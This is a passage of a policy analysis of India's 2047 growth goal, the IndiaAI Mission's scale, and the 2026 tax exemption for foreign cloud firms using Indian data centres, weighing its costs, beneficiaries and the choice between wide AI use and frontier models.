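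These rates are for income in current dollars, so they include inflation and changes in the exchange rate. Governments usually report real GDP growth, which is the growth of total output with inflation removed. The World Bank says India's real GDP needs to grow by an average of 7.8% a year until 2047, compared with a past average of 6.3%.

The 7.8% and 9.2% growth rates are compatible under fairly ordinary assumptions. If the population grows by 0.6% a year, real GDP growth of 7.8% raises output per person by about 7.2%. The other two points must come from Indian prices rising faster than the rupee falls against the dollar, for example with inflation at 4% and the rupee losing 2% a year. The table shows how much the result depends on this difference.

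| Average real GDP growth | Income per person in 2047 if prices outpace the rupee's fall by 2 points a year | If the rupee falls as fast as prices rise |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | $13,400 | $8,900 |
| 7.0% | $15,400 | $10,300 |
| 7.8% | $18,000 | $12,000 |

The exchange rate therefore matters as much as growth, and the rupee has been weakening. In March 2026 an opposition MP complained in the Lok Sabha that it had reached a record low of 93.94 to the dollar.

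Even $18,000 per person may not make India a high-income country. The World Bank's threshold is currently about $14,375, but the bank raises it with inflation. If it rises 2% a year, it will be about $21,800 in 2047.

### How the government connects AI to the goal

In March 2025 Sangeeta Yadav, a member of the upper house, asked what the government was doing with AI, blockchain and quantum computing to pursue the 2047 vision, which sectors had priority and how much money each had. Jitin Prasada, junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), replied in *AI and Automation-Based Interventions under Viksit Bharat 2047 Vision* (2025). He put the IndiaAI Mission first, ahead of some small blockchain projects and a Rs 6,003.65 crore quantum programme. He gave the Mission's total outlay and described its pillars, but did not give an amount for any sector or estimate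 what the Mission would add to growth.

In their February 2026 summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, officials similarly described AI as a "catalyst" for inclusive growth, competitiveness and the 2047 vision. They also called India's approach "deployment-first", meaning that it prioritises putting AI to use.

In the 2026–27 budget speech, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman mentioned AI 11 times. The Takshashila Institution found that every mention concerned a use of AI, in fields such as farming, education and accessibility for disabled people. One was Bharat-VISTAAR, a planned service that will draw on agricultural databases to advise farmers in several languages. Sitharaman also proposed a committee to bring AI into school curricula and study its effects on jobs. She set a target of a 10% share of the world's services market by 2047, according to India's World. The target does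 not include a figure for AI's contribution.

The 2047 goal gives the Mission a purpose but no target. A target would need an amount, a date and some way of telling whether the Mission had caused the result, which GDP figures cannot provide. If the Mission raised growth by a tenth of a percentage point every year until 2047, the economy would end up about 2% larger. On $30 trillion, that is roughly $600 billion, or nearly 500 times the Mission's outlay. The prospect of such a gain makes almost any spending on AI easy to justify, but the gain itself would be very hard to check. A poor monsoon or a jump in oil prices can change a year's growth by much more than a tenth of a point, so the national accounts would look much the same if the Mission had achieved nothing.

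### The data-centre tax holiday

One AI measure in the 2026–27 budget runs until 2047. It exempts foreign cloud companies from Indian tax on certain income they earn using data centres in India. The exemption covers 21 tax years, from 2026–27 to 2046–47.

It addresses a risk that tax lawyers call permanent establishment. If a foreign company has a sufficient business presence in a country, that country can tax the profits connected with that presence. Even placing a server in an Indian data centre could start a dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tax Investment with Tax Certainty* (2026). Lawyers told Reuters that foreign companies feared India might one day tax their global income on this basis, according to *Tax relief for foreign firms using local data centres*, a Reuters story in Gulf Daily News.

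The Finance Bill, which TaxGuru reproduces, set several conditions. Parliament loosened them six months later (PRS Legislative Research, *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, 2026). The changes passed on 10 August, and the president assented to them on 17 August (Outlook Business, *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act Get President's Assent*, 2026).

| Condition | February 2026 | Since August 2026 |
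|---|---|---|
| Government must name the foreign company | Yes | No |
| MeitY must name the data centre, under an approved scheme | Yes | No |
| Who runs the data centre | An Indian company that owns it | An Indian company that owns or leases it |
| Foreign company's own role | It may not own or operate any of the centre's infrastructure | Same |
| Sales to users in India | Only through an Indian reseller | Same |
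| Information for the tax authorities | As the rules require | Same |

An "Indian company" in this sense need not have Indian owners. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) describes how the rules work when the data centre and the foreign company are related, and Studycafe's *Budget 2026 Brings Tax Relief for Foreign Cloud Companies in India* reports that a foreign company's subsidiary gets the same treatment as an Indian-owned operator. Google's Indian subsidiary could therefore own the data centre while its American parent claimed the exemption. Commentators on both sides seem to have missed this. The columnist Arun (2026), in *We Don't Need No Data-Centre Coddling*, objected that Google would get no exemption if it used a data centre it wholly owned. In ThePrint's *Who are the real winners in the cloud services tax holiday* (2026), KBS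 Sidhu, a retired civil servant, praised the measure for keeping ownership Indian.

For example, suppose an American company earns $200 million from European customers, using a data centre in Mumbai that its subsidiary runs at a cost of $100 million a year. Under a "safe harbour" rule, the tax authorities will accept the subsidiary's accounts without a detailed check if it declares a profit of 15% of its costs, or $15 million. At a tax rate of 25%, India collects $3.75 million. The parent pays the subsidiary $115 million. India does not tax the remaining $85 million, from which the parent covers its other expenses.

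The tax treatment of sales inside India is less clear. The reseller pays tax on its profit, but that profit may be only a small margin on what it pays the foreign company. Two tax lawyers wrote in Bloomberg Government that the exemption does not cover services to Indian customers. But the law exempts "any income" from procuring data-centre services, provided that Indian sales go through a reseller, and a company could argue that "any income" includes its profit on sales to the reseller. The wording is also odd, because a company earns its income by selling cloud services rather than procuring data-centre services. Vasudevan, Bhardwaj and Manaktala (2026) write in *Rewiring digital nexus* that the new framework leaves several questions unresolved.

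### What the holiday may cost and who gains

The government does not appear to have published an estimate of the tax it will give up. The cost depends on what foreign companies would have done without the exemption. For every $1 billion of yearly profit that India could have taxed at 35%, its basic rate for foreign companies, the exemption costs about Rs 3,150 crore a year, three times the Mission's budget for 2026–27. But if a company would have served the same customers from Singapore, India loses nothing and gains the tax that the data centre's operator pays.

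Arun thinks the companies would have come without the exemption, and there is good evidence for this. Large American cloud companies had announced about $67.5 billion of investment in India before the budget, including $15 billion from Google. Sidhu replies that the exemption makes India cheaper than Singapore or the United Arab Emirates for serving customers outside India. Both may be right, in which case the exemption will affect how much foreign work the new centres do more than whether companies build them.

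Vaishnaw said the exemption could attract up to $200 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Budget 2026–27*. The Press Information Bureau reported that investments of nearly $70 billion were already under way that month, with another $90 billion announced. If the $200 billion includes those investments, at most about a fifth of it would be new.

Sitharaman defended the exemption in the Lok Sabha in March, saying its "structural conditionalities" would keep value and jobs in India. She expected lakhs of direct and indirect jobs, according to MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026). Few of these will be inside data centres. A one-gigawatt centre employs at most about 1,000 people, according to *Tax holidays for foreign data centres is not in public interest*, a protest against the measure by the campaign group AIFAP. India had about 1.3 gigawatts of cloud data-centre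 capacity in February and expects four to five times as much by 2030. At that ratio, the growth would create 4,000 to 5,000 permanent jobs. The rest would have to come from construction, suppliers and the businesses that use the centres.

Data centre operators, such as those of the Adani, Reliance and Tata groups, are the companies in India most certain to benefit. They still pay normal tax, but Sidhu expects foreign customers to pay them higher rents because of the exemption. He also expects cloud services to get cheaper for Indian startups, but that will happen only if operators add capacity faster than foreign demand grows. Until then, the exemption could make computing scarcer for Indian users. Yotta, one of the operators Sidhu names, also supplies the Mission, and the exemption gives it another reason to prefer foreign customers.

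Arun argues that Indian AI developers gain nothing when Microsoft serves Indonesian clients from India. That is a little too strong, since a larger industry would train more engineers and might eventually lower prices. But the exemption's conditions don't require a foreign company to share capacity with Indian researchers or test the AI systems it runs.

The February version would have made it easier to ask for such things, because MeitY had to name each data centre and could have turned down one that used scarce water, or asked for some GPU time for universities. The industry body Nasscom lobbied against this, arguing that the exemption should provide certainty about tax and not become a way to impose unrelated conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing, according to IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). Nasscom had a point about certainty, because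 a company can't plan for 20 years around an approval that an official might withhold. But the government gave up the approvals without putting any public duties into the law in their place.

Two months later the government was preparing a separate data-centre policy. Residents of Mumbai and Visakhapatnam had protested against centres planned by Amazon and Google over their water and electricity use, according to Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy as concerns grow* (2026). Such a policy could set rules for every data centre, whoever its customers are, which would be fairer than attaching conditions only to the tax exemption. Meanwhile, India had 80 data centres in development in the third quarter of 2026, 14% more than before, and over half were larger than 50 megawatts, according to Business Standard's *India's data centre expansion shifts to larger facilities* (2026).

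The government can still find out what the exemption costs because it kept the power to demand information from companies that claim it. If the rules made each company report its exempt income, the finance ministry could publish the total every year.

### The Mission in scale

The Mission's outlay of about $1.25 billion is 0.04% of one year's GDP, based on the 2024 figure of $3.36 trillion. Spread over five years, it comes to about 74 paise (hundredths of a rupee) for every Rs 10,000 the economy produces. The table compares the outlay with other sums, converting dollars at Rs 90.

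| Programme or investment | Rs lakh crore | Multiple of the Mission's outlay |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, five-year outlay | 0.10 | 1 |
| Second phase of the semiconductor programme | 1.27 | 12 |
| Google's planned AI data centre in Andhra Pradesh | 1.35 | 13 |
| Data-centre investment under way, February 2026 | 6.3 | 61 |
| Further data-centre investment announced | 8.1 | 78 |

These are approvals and plans, not spending, and companies often build less than they announce. The private sums also pay for land, buildings and power equipment, and much of the capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers rather than AI. Even so, private companies will decide how much computing India has, and the Mission can only influence who uses a small part of it.

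When the Cabinet approved the second phase of the semiconductor programme in July 2026, the government expected it to strengthen national security and establish technological leadership, according to Business Today. The government gives similar reasons for sovereign AI models. It can evidently approve very large sums for a technology it considers strategic, but so far it has not done so for AI.

### Wide use or frontier capability

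Some people think India should concentrate on spreading AI through farming, health, schools and public services, using whatever models are good enough. Others think a country of India's size has to pay for models close to the best in the world.

The government has been moving towards the first view. Vaishnaw now favours small models for many needs, and the Economic Survey has warned against expanding AI without a clear economic purpose. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) sums up the approach as "diffusion over dominance".

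The economic case for this is good. An economy grows mainly when large numbers of people produce more, and more than two-fifths of Indian workers are in farming. If Bharat-VISTAAR raised the income of one crore farmers by Rs 1,000 a year each, the total gain would be Rs 1,000 crore a year, as much as the Mission's budget for 2026–27. India would not have to pay for the research behind the models, and it could switch when a better or cheaper one came out. Wide use also serves the social aims of Viksit Bharat more directly than a large model does.

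When this strategy goes wrong, the cause usually has little to do with AI. Good advice about pests doesn't help a farmer who can't buy the right pesticide, and a tool that finds tuberculosis earlier saves nobody if the clinic has no drugs. Software can be a small part of what it costs to make these tools useful, so "modest public cost" may be true of the AI budget but not of the health budget.

Arun argues for frontier capability on national security grounds, as supporters of sovereign models do. But that argument applies to a limited set of uses, and a model somewhat behind the best might be enough for many of them.

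India's exports are a broader reason for the spending. Its IT services companies sell more than $220 billion of work abroad each year, equal to about 6.5% of GDP in 2024. Much of that work is writing and maintaining software, which AI models are getting very good at. If customers use an AI model instead of Indian engineers, the income goes to the model's owner. On this view, frontier AI capability protects an industry India already depends on, and without it India would struggle to reach its target of a 10% share of world services by 2047. Indian firms might still do well by selling services built on other companies' models, but those companies could also compete with them.

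Supporters of frontier spending also have to explain how the government would spend the money. Rohit Kumar of the consultancy The Quantum Hub told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the Mission had lost momentum just when Indian AI needed sustained support. But the finance ministry halved the allocation after the Mission had failed to use most of the money it had. A programme ten times as large would need chips, electricity, experienced researchers and faster approvals, which a larger budget alone would not provide.

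The Mission's spending currently fits neither strategy well. The outlay is too small for a serious attempt at the frontier, yet most of the committed GPU subsidy goes to model builders, and the pillar that pays for applications has less than 7% of the outlay. The Takshashila Institution partly defends this by arguing that the government wants the Indian models mainly to help people use public services in their own languages, which would make them part of the strategy of wide use. If so, MeitY should judge the models by how well they work for a Marathi-speaking farmer on a cheap phone, and a target of more than 100 billion parameters is a poor way to achieve that.

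The government could collect much of the evidence it needs to choose between spending on wide use of AI and spending on frontier models. It could introduce Bharat-VISTAAR a year early in randomly chosen districts and compare farmers' incomes there with those in other districts. Large gains at a low cost per farmer would favour wide use, especially if cheap or freely available models did nearly as well as the best ones. The case for frontier spending would strengthen if foreign companies began to withhold their best models from Indian customers, or if the models India could get fell further behind the ones it could not. Falling revenue at Indian IT companies would also strengthen that case, but only if customers were moving their spending to the owners of the models. If customers were paying less for the same software, an Indian frontier model would face the same falling prices.
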